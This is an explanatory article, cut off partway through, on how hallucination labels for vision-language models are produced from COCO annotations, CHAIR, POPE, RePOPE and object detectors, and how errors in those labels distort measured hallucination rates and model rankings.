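# How hallucination labels are made in multimodal evaluation, and how their errors limit what can be measured

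## What a hallucination label is and what goes into one

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question or an instruction, and produces text. It can caption a photograph, read a street sign or describe an X-ray. The model hallucinates when its text contains something the image does not support, such as a dog in an empty street or a green shirt on a man wearing a blue one. The surrounding text is fluent and often correct, which makes the error easy to miss.

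The term "hallucination" is older than multimodal models. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min et al., 2025) traces its use in computer vision to a useful technique, in which programs sharpen a low-resolution picture by filling in plausible detail. Language researchers adopted the term separately. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025), they first used it for a machine translation with no connection to the source sentence, and then for any passage of a summary that the source document does not support, even a true one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) applied it to captions that mention absent objects. In the paper's opening example, a model describes a woman with a cell phone sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the image.

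For images and text, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define hallucination as content "either unsupported by or contradictory to" the input image. This definition excludes omissions, so a caption that leaves out half the room is incomplete but contains no hallucination. It includes claims that are true but unsupported by the image. If the picture shows a generic tropical beach, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination even if the photo was taken there. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses a wider definition that also includes conflicts with established world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, though most of the image-to-text benchmarks it lists test only agreement with the image.

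A hallucination label records a decision about whether the image supports a piece of text, which can be an answer, sentence, phrase or object mention. Evaluators have to make these decisions before they can count hallucinations.

### Labelling one caption

Imagine a photograph of a small kitchen. A white stove stands against the wall with a sink to its right. On the stove there is a red kettle and nothing else. The room also has a wooden table with two chairs, a shelf holding a tin marked RICE, and a window with daylight in it. A model produces this caption:

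> This kitchen has a white stove with a sink to its right. A blue kettle sits on the stove beside a microwave. Three chairs stand around a wooden table. A tin on the shelf reads SPICE. It is early morning.

Labelling starts by splitting the text into units, here five sentences. The labeller (whatever assigns the labels) then compares each unit with a reference, the record of what the image contains. The reference may be the photograph itself or a written stand-in, such as a list of objects or a caption someone wrote earlier. A stand-in can be incomplete. If the list has a stove, a sink, a table and chairs but no kettle, the labeller will find no support for the kettle, even though it is visible in the photograph.

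Next, a rule turns the comparison into a label. If the rule is to mark every sentence that the image contradicts, the second, third and fourth sentences are hallucinated. If the rule is to mark every sentence that the image fails to support, the fifth joins them, because daylight in a window does not settle the hour. The last step is to aggregate the labels into a rate, and here the same caption can produce almost any figure:

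| What is counted | Hallucinated | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct objects named, checked for existence | 1 (the microwave) | 8 | 12.5% |
| Sentences naming a nonexistent object | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Sentences that the image contradicts | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Sentences that the image contradicts or fails to support | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Captions with any hallucination | 1 | 1 | 100% |

There is no arithmetic mistake in the table. The rows measure different things in the same forty words. The first two correspond to a pair of rates that Rohrbach and colleagues defined under the name CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance):

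CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Answers to questions need a slightly different sum, because a model may get the answer right and then add something false. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, keep the two apart. Their main rate is the share of responses whose main answer does not match the reference answer. A second figure gives the average number of extra claims per response that contradict the image. Their overall rate is the share of responses with either fault:

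Overall rate = (1/N) × the number of responses i where Answerᵢ ≠ Referenceᵢ or Extraᵢ > 0

Suppose a model is asked what colour a kettle is and replies that it is red and stands next to a microwave. If the colour is right but the claim about the microwave is false, the response adds nothing to the hallucination rate for main answers, one claim to the count of hallucinated extras, and one response to the overall hallucination rate. A benchmark that checks only the main answer would record no hallucination.

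### The size of the unit

Labels on whole answers are simple to assign, but they do not show where an error is, and a single wrong word can cause a long, otherwise careful description to be labelled as hallucinated. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) describes a shift from labelling whole responses to labelling spans (marked stretches of text) and single tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time). Correcting a caption, or training a model on its particular mistakes, requires knowing where the errors are.

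With smaller units, however, people can disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. Mickus and colleagues instruct annotators to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, which in the kettle example means only "blue". *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) marks both the property and the object it belongs to, so "blue" and "kettle" both count as hallucinated. A method that flagged only "blue" would find the whole error under the first convention and half of it under the second. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) chose sentences as the main unit in *HalDec-Bench*, partly because they consider span labels more subjective.

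Another option is to split each sentence into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. The second sentence of the kitchen caption contains at least four: there is a kettle, it is blue, it is on the stove, and there is a microwave beside it. Two of these four are false, but a different split would give a different fraction. Liu and colleagues therefore treat claim extraction as a choice that an evaluation's designer has to make and state.

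### Contradicted and unsupported content

The photograph shows a red kettle, so it rules out the blue kettle, but it neither confirms nor rules out that it was early morning.

Liu and colleagues set this out formally. An evaluation needs a reference that fixes what is true, a specification of how much of it the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. If the photograph shows a three-legged cat, for example, the policy decides whether the photograph or general knowledge about cats prevails. Given these, each claim c about an input x receives one of three values:

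T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

Under one definition, an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count, so "It is early morning" would be acceptable. Under the definition of Mickus and colleagues, the same sentence is a hallucination because it is unsupported. Saito and colleagues have annotators mark sentences as correct, incorrect or unknown, and exclude the unknown ones from the evaluation. The same sentence can therefore be labelled acceptable, labelled a hallucination or excluded, depending on the labelling scheme, even if the labellers make no mistakes.

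The distinction also matters when the reference is a stand-in. In a text-only study of question answering, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. They then compare two rules:

- **Faithfulness to the reference:** the answer is hallucinated if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c.
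- **Factual correctness:** the answer is hallucinated if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

Both rules mark an answer as hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or adds a false detail. They disagree when an answer adds a true detail that the reference omits. Applied to images, the first rule would mark a mention of the kettle that is in the image but missing from the object list as hallucinated, and the second would not.

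A few words in the instructions often determine whether a hallucination label covers all unsupported content or only content that contradicts the image. The guidelines that Mickus and colleagues gave to human annotators define hallucination as content that the image does not support, while the prompt for their automatic labeller first describes it as text that contradicts the image. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry to a shared task on marking hallucinated spans, uses a prompt that requires marking anything "not clearly supported", with a low confidence value for doubtful spans. Even with the same instructions, careful people can disagree about whether guesses and inferences count as hallucinations.

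### Kinds of error

The kitchen caption contains a nonexistent object (the microwave), a wrong attribute (blue), a wrong count (three chairs) and misread text (SPICE). If it had put the sink to the left of the stove, it would also have contained a wrong relation. Detecting these errors requires different kinds of evidence. A list of object names can expose the microwave, but it doesn't include the colour of the kettle or the lettering on the tin, so a hallucination rate based on such a list covers only nonexistent objects.

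Researchers also classify the errors differently. Mickus and colleagues give miscounting its own class, the survey by Chen and colleagues puts it among object-level errors, and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a type of attribute error. Park and colleagues would class the misplaced sink as a relationship error, while Mickus and colleagues would class it as a mischaracterization. Two benchmarks that report a figure for "attribute hallucination" may therefore be counting different mistakes.

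### Four labellers

Most labels come from one of four sources.

- **A matching rule** compares the words of an output with annotations that people made earlier, often for another purpose.
- **An object detector**, a vision model that finds and names objects in an image, supplies an object list where no such annotations exist.
- **Human annotators** look at the image, read the text and mark it according to written instructions.
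- **A judge** is a language model or vision-language model that receives similar instructions as a prompt and returns the labels.

The source of the labels often depends on what is available. *GLSim* (2025) focuses on nonexistent objects but also includes a test on attributes and relations. It used GPT-4o to label that test because there was no comprehensive benchmark with labels of that kind.

### What the labels are for

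One use of labels is to score a model: collect its outputs, label them and report a hallucination rate. (Some benchmarks avoid free text by asking yes/no questions about objects, which moves the labels into the answer key.)

The other use of labels is to build and test hallucination detectors, which are methods that predict whether an output is hallucinated. A probe is a small classifier that makes this prediction from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the image and the text. Researchers use labels both to train a probe and to check its predictions. For example, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use CHAIR labels to test methods that rely on such internal signals. They chose to study objects in captions partly because they think that setting has the clearest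 ground truth.

The survey by Chen and colleagues points out that automatic detection methods help to build benchmarks by reducing the need for human annotation, and that benchmarks in turn provide the labels for developing detection methods. Errors in either can therefore carry over to the other.

Such tests often use four metrics, which can be illustrated with ten sentences. A hallucination detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspect sentences. The labels mark four sentences as hallucinated (H) and six as supported (S).

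| Sentence | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Label | H | H | S | H | S | S | H | S | S | S |

With a threshold of 0.5, the hallucination detector flags sentences a to e.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of hallucinated items that the method flags: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
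- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. It is high only when both are high.
- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated item scores above a random supported one. Four hallucinated and six supported sentences make 24 pairs, and 20 of them are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

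Plain accuracy is less informative here, because the method is right on 7 of 10 sentences and a method that never flagged anything would be right on 6.

### Two directions of error

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct, but a label can be wrong in two ways. A false hallucination label marks supported content as hallucinated, which raises a model's measured hallucination rate. A missed hallucination is hallucinated content labeled as supported, which lowers the rate. If the two kinds of error balance, the measured rate is correct even though many of the labels are wrong.

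When hallucinations are rare, a labeller with the same error rate on hallucinated and supported sentences overestimates how common hallucinations are. For example, if 100 of 1,000 sentences are hallucinated and the labeller errs on 5% of each group, it misses 5 hallucinations and wrongly marks 45 supported sentences as hallucinated. The measured rate is 14% instead of 10%, and almost a third of the sentences labelled hallucinated are supported.

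When a hallucination detector is tested, a hallucination the labeller missed can lower its measured precision, and a false hallucination label can lower its measured recall. Suppose sentence c in the table is really hallucinated and the labeller missed it. The detector was right to flag it, but the test counts a false alarm, so measured precision is 0.60 when it should be 0.80. Suppose instead that the only wrong label is on sentence g, which is labelled hallucinated but is supported. The detector was right not to flag it, but measured recall is 0.75 when it should be 1. A probe trained on such labels learns to flag supported text from the false hallucination labels and to pass hallucinated text from the missed hallucinations.

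A single figure for a labeller's agreement with people can hide which of these errors is more common. Valjakka and colleagues therefore calculate both the share of supported answers each labeller marks as hallucinated and the share of hallucinated answers it misses.

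## Labels taken from existing image annotations

A matching rule needs a record of what the image contains. For object hallucinations, that record is usually the annotations in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced the collection for training and testing programs that recognise objects. In 2018, researchers began using the annotations to decide which words in a caption were hallucinated.

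### How COCO records what is in an image

Lin and colleagues wanted categories that a four-year-old would recognise. They combined an older dataset's categories with common words for visible things, and asked children aged four to eight to name every object they could see. They then voted on the 272 candidates and kept 91. All 91 are "things" with clear edges, such as people, chairs and dogs, so sky and grass are not included.

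The 2014 release of COCO left out eleven of the dataset's 91 object categories. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous, windows and mirrors were too hard to label, and blenders were too rare. Plates were left out because they were confused with bowls, and desks because they were confused with dining tables. The remaining 80 categories became the standard vocabulary for measuring object hallucination.

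Eight crowd workers looked at each image and marked one example of every category they found. A category provisionally counted as present if any of the eight marked it. Eight workers then looked for further examples. A single worker traced the outline of each object or reported that the object was not there, and several others checked the outline.

The any-of-eight rule catches more objects but also lets in more mistakes, which Lin and colleagues relied on later stages to remove. If each worker has an independent 50% chance of noticing an object, all eight will miss it only 0.5⁸ of the time, or about 0.4%. Lin and colleagues estimated that eight workers found over 99% of the categories present, based on how new finds tailed off as they added workers. Seven co-authors also labelled some images as experts. They often disagreed about whether a category was present, because the image was unclear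 or because they understood the category differently.

Each image also has five captions written by people.

### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues turned these annotations into hallucination labels in 2018 with CHAIR. It works in four steps.

1. Split the caption into words and make each word singular, so that "chairs" becomes "chair".
2. Map the words to COCO categories with a list of synonyms. "Player" becomes person, and, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains, "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all become dog. Without this step, a model that wrote "dog" where the human caption had "puppy" would appear to hallucinate. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Words that match no category drop out.
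3. Build the reference set for the image. It contains every category with an outline in the image, plus every category that the same word matching finds in the human captions.
4. Label a mention as hallucinated if its category is not in the reference set.

The earlier kitchen caption mentions a stove, sink, blue kettle, microwave, three chairs, table, tin and shelf. Suppose the photograph is in COCO, with outlines for an oven, a sink and two chairs. Nobody outlined the table, because it did not look like a dining table, but one of the five human captions mentions "a table". The synonym list maps "stove" to oven and "table" to dining table.

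| Words in the caption | COCO category | In the reference set? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove (twice) | oven | Yes, from the outlines | Supported |
| sink | sink | Yes, from the outlines | Supported |
| microwave | microwave | No | Hallucinated |
| chairs | chair | Yes, from the outlines | Supported |
| table | dining table | Yes, from a human caption | Supported |
| kettle, tin, shelf | none | – | Not checked |

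CHAIR recognises six mentions, of which one is hallucinated, and one of the five sentences contains it:

CHAIRᵢ = 1 ÷ 6 = 16.7%

CHAIRₛ = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

The table in this example shows why the reference set uses both object outlines and captions. People call many things a table that COCO's annotators did not outline as a dining table, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and they considered those higher rates incorrect in practice.

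With both sources, they found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of all hallucinated objects, and the dining table was the most common for all but one model. Some of those tables were probably in the images, given how much trouble the category had already caused.

Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions for 500 images from 1 to 5. Combining CHAIR with standard measures of caption quality raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.25–0.28 to 0.28–0.32. But the raters scored how good a caption was overall, so the test is little help in judging how many individual labels were right.

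### From sentences to captions

In 2018 a caption was a single sentence of about nine words, so the share of sentences with a hallucination equalled the share of captions with one. Current models write paragraphs, and most researchers now report the share of captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) both define CHAIRₛ this way. By this definition, the kitchen caption scores 100% instead of 20%.

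CHAIRₛ is very sensitive to caption length. Li and colleagues asked the same models first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer with the second request, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's captions became almost three times as long, and its rate rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP wrote very short captions both times and stayed below 4%. A model can therefore get a low rate by describing very little. To guard against this, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* also reports object recall, the share of the reference objects that the captions mention.

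CHAIR is still regularly used to evaluate new models, although its object list dates from 2014 and its matching rule from 2018. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* applies the official vocabulary and the combined reference set to 500 COCO images, and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) also uses 500. Chen and colleagues' October 2026 study of internal signals used CHAIR on 5,000 images to label captions from six models, including Gemma 4.

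### What CHAIR mislabels and what it never checks

Suppose the kitchen did have a microwave, half hidden in a corner, but neither the annotators nor the caption writers recorded it. CHAIR would still label the microwave as hallucinated, as it does with any COCO object that a generated caption mentions but the reference set lacks.

Now suppose the kitchen had no kettle, tin or shelf, and the model invented all three. The score would again stay the same, because none of them is among COCO's 80 categories. More accurate annotation of those categories would not catch these hallucinations. The synonym list hides other errors. If a caption calls a chihuahua a poodle, the list maps both words to "dog", and the mention counts as supported.

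Other errors come from reading words without their context. Chen and colleagues list several:

- A caption of an empty park remarks that people would enjoy it on a sunny afternoon. CHAIR labels "people" as hallucinated.
- A caption quotes the words on a shirt, and the quotation mentions a cat. CHAIR looks for a cat in the image.
- A caption uses "orange" for a colour, and CHAIR looks for the fruit. This happened so often with two of the models that Chen and colleagues removed the word from their main analysis, though keeping it led to the same conclusions.
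- A caption describes two people where there is one. CHAIR finds a person in the reference set and accepts both.

The first three are false hallucination labels and the last is a missed hallucination.

In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) measured how much CHAIR's closed vocabulary matters. They first tested it on FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which one object has been swapped for a similar one, such as a car for a bus. CHAIR identified the swapped object in 79.0% of the altered captions. They then built a similar set from nocaps, an image collection with many objects outside COCO's categories, and CHAIR identified only 14.4%. On a third set, which experts had labelled by hand, CHAIR correctly located a hallucination in 6.7% of the captions that had one. This set was especially hard for CHAIR because it also included wrong verbs and relations.

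ALOHa uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption. It then pairs them with reference objects by similarity of meaning and treats a poor match as a likely hallucination. It ignores objects that the caption mentions only as a possibility.

| Correctly located hallucinations | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects, COCO images (FOIL) | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Swapped objects, nocaps images | 14.4% | 45.2% |
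| Expert-labelled captions | 6.7% | 20.3% |

ALOHa does better than exact matching against a fixed list outside COCO's vocabulary, but much worse inside it, where exact matching works well. Matching by similarity also introduces errors. In one example, ALOHa accepted a hallucinated electric guitar because the reference contained an acoustic one. ALOHa still needs reference captions, and Petryk and colleagues warn that it does poorly when those captions leave out much of the scene.

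Two other extensions also use language models. According to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), OpenCHAIR uses computer-generated images of a wider range of objects and a language model to judge which objects in a caption are hallucinated. *THRONE* (2024) keeps COCO's images and categories but uses open-source language models to interpret free-form answers. Widening the vocabulary therefore adds a second model, whose mistakes also end up in the labels.

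### POPE

Li and colleagues found that CHAIR's results changed substantially with the wording of the prompt, and proposed avoiding captions. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The model answers yes or no, so nobody has to interpret its prose, and the correct answers come from COCO's annotations.

POPE takes 500 COCO images with more than three annotated objects and asks six questions about each. Three concern objects that COCO lists for the image, so the correct answer is "yes". The other three concern objects that COCO does not list, so the correct answer is "no". There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

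- **Random:** any three categories that COCO does not list for the image. For the kitchen, these might be a giraffe, a kite and a bus.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent categories in the whole dataset that COCO does not list for the image, such as a person or a car.
- **Adversarial:** the three unlisted categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image. For the kitchen, these might be a refrigerator, a microwave and a bowl.

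Each version has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions. The "yes" questions are the same in all three.

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial versions on two patterns they had noticed in captions. Roughly half of the objects that models hallucinated were among COCO's ten most frequent categories. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten categories that most often appear with one.

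POPE's main score is F1, with "yes" as the positive class, so a hallucination, which is a "yes" to an absent object, counts as a false positive. Tests of hallucination detectors instead treat the hallucinated class as positive. Of the five models tested in 2023, InstructBLIP did best, with F1 scores of 89.3% on the random version, 83.5% on the popular one and 78.5% on the adversarial one. Three of the other models answered "yes" more than 95% of the time.

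Li and colleagues also argued that POPE was more stable than CHAIR, but they tested this with LLaVA, which was a poor choice because it almost always said "yes" to POPE's questions. Across four wordings of each, the standard deviation was 0.78 points for POPE's F1 and 3.22 for CHAIRᵢ. A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA scored between 66.7% and 68.7%, so changing the wording could hardly change its score.

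Later work has extended POPE beyond its original images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a 27,000-question version that adds images from A-OKVQA and GQA. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports POPE alongside CHAIR. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) also uses POPE, and applies POPE's method to Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 categories. The Pascal VOC version has 9,000 questions, covering one listed and three unlisted objects per image.

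POPE has the same two built-in flaws as CHAIR. If an object is present but unannotated, the answer key is "no", so a model that correctly answers "yes" is scored as hallucinating. POPE also never asks about objects outside COCO's 80 categories, such as kettles. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) argue in *DASH* that this limit makes a benchmark underestimate how often models report absent objects.

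### RePOPE

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the original labels. Two people looked at all 500 images and agreed on a new label for every question: "yes", "no", or "ambiguous" if it was unclear whether the object was there.

| POPE's answer | Version | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
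| No | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Total | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Almost a quarter of the "yes" answers were wrong or ambiguous. Most of the wrong ones involved a similar or related object. COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" answers involved objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. COCO's annotators disagreed on whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether an airport vehicle is a car.

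If annotators overlooked an object, the resulting wrong "no" label can cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination. A wrong "yes" label can hide a hallucination, as when a model claims to see a motorcycle and is marked correct although the image shows only a scooter. In POPE, wrong "yes" labels are over five times as common as wrong "no" labels, so missed hallucinations are the bigger problem. This fits the way Lin and colleagues collected the data, since only one of eight workers had to mark a category for it to be proposed.

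### One model's hallucinations, recounted

On the random version, correcting the labels nearly doubled the measured rate of wrong "yes" answers for Ovis2-8B, an open-weight model. It answered "yes" to 22 of the 1,500 questions whose official answer was "no" (1.5%), and to 45 of the 1,615 questions whose corrected answer was "no" (2.8%).

The set of "no" questions grew because 139 former "yes" questions joined it, while 24 of the original "no" questions turned out to be ambiguous or mislabeled. At most 22 of the 45 false positives under the corrected labels can come from the original "no" questions, so at least 23, more than half, must come from the 139 relabeled ones. In those cases the model reported an object that was not there, and POPE marked the answer as correct.

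Those 139 questions make up less than 9% of the corrected "no" set but account for more than half of the wrong answers. Ovis2-8B answered "yes" to at least 17% of them, compared with at most 1.5% of the rest, probably because people and models find the same things confusing. Both are much more likely to mistake a scooter for a motorcycle than to see a motorcycle on an empty road. The label errors are therefore systematic. They depend on the content of the image and cluster on the questions that would be best at exposing hallucinations.

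The wrong labels also lowered the model's score. It correctly answered "no" to at least 94 of the 139 questions, but POPE counted those answers as failures to see an object. They make up at least 44% of the 210 such failures in its original score.

On the popular version, the number of false positives barely changed, from 74 to 73. The same 139 questions, which are also in this version, added at least 23 false positives, so at least 24 of the original 74 must have disappeared because the object was there after all or the case was ambiguous. The original total was therefore close to the corrected one, although about a third or more of the errors it counted were not established hallucinations. On the adversarial version, the count fell from 132 to 114. Ovis2-8B hallucinated six times as often on adversarial questions as on random ones by the original labels, and about two and a half times as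 often by the corrected labels.

Neuhaus and Hein found the same pattern in most of the 17 models they tested. False positives nearly doubled on the random version, changed little on the popular one and fell slightly on the adversarial one.

### Changes in the ranking

The models' ranking changed considerably. This table gives F1 averaged over the three versions, with each model's rank among the 17 in brackets.

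| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE | Share of "yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 41.2% |

The models that fell after the corrections had said "yes" most often. Half of POPE's official answers are "yes", but after the corrections only about 43% are. Under the original key, models scored higher for agreeing with doubtful "yes" labels, and more cautious models scored lower. InternVL2.5-78B's recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4% once the doubtful labels were gone, and its precision hardly changed. InternVL2.5-26B already had a recall of 93.5%, so it had less to gain, and its precision fell from 87.1% to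 84.8%.

On the random version alone, Ovis2-4B climbed from eighth place to first, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO dropped from third to fifteenth.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these ranking changes. First, only 1.3 points separated first and tenth place in the original scores, so a small disturbance was enough to reorder the models. Second, RePOPE both corrects wrong labels and removes ambiguous questions. Among the "yes" questions, it removes 207 and corrects 139. The published rankings do not separate the two effects, so some of the movement comes from dropping questions that have no clear answer.

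Even so, a model that answered every question correctly would lose points under the original answer key. Neuhaus and Hein say the corrections do not make POPE much harder, since many models already answer over 90% of both kinds of question correctly. They recommend using it with a benchmark that has more difficult absent objects, such as DASH-B.

### Why a benchmark inherits the errors of its dataset

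Other work on COCO has found the same kinds of mistake. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of object outlines and found imprecise edges, objects without an outline and outlines with the wrong category. Imprecise edges do not affect hallucination labels, which only use the category names. A missing outline matters if it leaves a category off the image's list, as when annotators overlook the only chair in a room. A wrong category can both add an absent object to the list and leave out the real one. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), which produced an earlier revision of POPE called POPE-R, found a plate labelled as a bowl. Lin and colleagues had dropped the plate category because of that confusion, but the photographs still contained plates.

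CHAIR and POPE assign labels by looking up a category in a list of the objects annotated in the image, rather than by checking the image itself, so any mistake in the list becomes a mistake in the label.

The way benchmarks choose objects can also make errors more common than they are in the dataset as a whole. Imagine that annotators overlook 3% of the objects in every category, and that 60% of kitchen photographs contain a chair. Among kitchens with no annotated chair, the share that do have one is

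(0.60 × 0.03) ÷ (0.60 × 0.03 + 0.40) = 4.3%

If one kitchen photograph in a thousand contains a giraffe, the same calculation gives 0.003%. The annotators are equally careful in both cases, but a "no" for the chair is over a thousand times more likely to be wrong. Adversarial sampling picks objects like the chair, which is presumably why Neuhaus and Hein found wrong "no" labels in 0.3% of random questions and 2.2% of adversarial ones. Captioning models also tend to mention objects common in the type of scene shown, so CHAIR is prone to the same problem.

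Label errors also matter more in a small test set than in a large training set. A model trained on all of COCO's 2.5 million labelled objects can tolerate some wrong labels. POPE has only 3,000 questions per version, and on the random version a good model makes a few dozen false positives. The answer key has 139 wrong "yes" labels, several times the number of hallucinations being counted.

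## Labels produced by object detectors and segmentation models

CHAIR and POPE depend on photographs that people have already annotated, and they cover only COCO's 80 object categories. To label other images or objects without more manual annotation, researchers run a second vision model on each image and use its output as the reference.

An ordinary object detector recognises a fixed set of categories. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any name as text, such as "kettle", and returns boxes around the regions that match it best, each with a score between 0 and 1. OWL-ViT, its successor OWLv2, Grounding DINO and YOLO World work this way. A segmentation model traces the outlines of regions and assigns each region a category.

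### From a caption to a label

The first step is to extract object names from the text. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a parser that turns "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" into triples such as (cat, is, black) and (cat, sit on, chair). If the middle term is "is" or "are", the program keeps only the first word, in this case "cat". It also drops nouns for things that are hard to draw a box around, such as feelings and quantities.

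The object detector then searches the image for each named object. The highest score among the boxes becomes the object's score. If that score is above a threshold, the object counts as present and its mention as supported. Otherwise, the mention counts as hallucinated.

Suppose an object detector gives these scores to the eight objects in the kitchen caption. Only the microwave is absent from the photograph.

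| Stove | Table | Sink | Chair | Kettle | Microwave | Shelf | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

| Threshold | Labelled hallucinated | False hallucination labels | Missed hallucinations | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | Tin | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | Microwave, shelf, tin | 2 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | Kettle, microwave, shelf, tin | 3 | 0 | 50% |

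Raising the threshold catches more hallucinations but also produces more false hallucination labels. No threshold labels all eight objects correctly, because the microwave scores higher than two objects that are there. At 0.1 the measured rate happens to be correct, although the labels on the tin and the microwave are both wrong.

The blue kettle passes at any threshold below 0.34 because the program searched only for "kettle" and did not check the color. It also did not check the number of chairs or the lettering on the tin.

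### Why researchers use them

Object detectors are fast. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, checked 1,569 object mentions in captions of 500 images, with four searches for each. This took about three minutes on one graphics card, including editing the captions. Peng and colleagues labelled sentences about roughly 4,000 images without human annotations, and consider object detectors more cost-effective than annotators for this work.

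These models also work on images that nobody could have annotated in advance, such as computer-generated ones. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses OWLv2 to record which of the requested objects appear in generated images.

The labels are also repeatable. The same image, query, model version and threshold should give the same label next year, which is hard to guarantee with a new group of annotators. Each box shows where the supposed object is, so a person can quickly check a doubtful case. A separate vision model may also avoid some of the errors that a vision-language model would repeat when checking its own answer, which Ren and colleagues give as a reason for using one.

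### Scores and wording

As Ren and colleagues explain, object detectors generally produce scores for ranking candidate regions, and the score can change substantially with the wording of the query. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean a 30% chance that the object is present, and a threshold that works for "kettle" may be wrong for "a photo of a kettle" or for another object.

Their method searches for each object with four phrasings and combines two kinds of evidence:

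S = √(S_sem × S_spa)

S_sem is the average of the four top scores. S_spa measures whether the phrasings produce boxes in the same place. It is the product of three numbers: the share of phrasings whose best boxes form the largest overlapping group, the average overlap within that group, and how clearly the best box outscores the runner-up.

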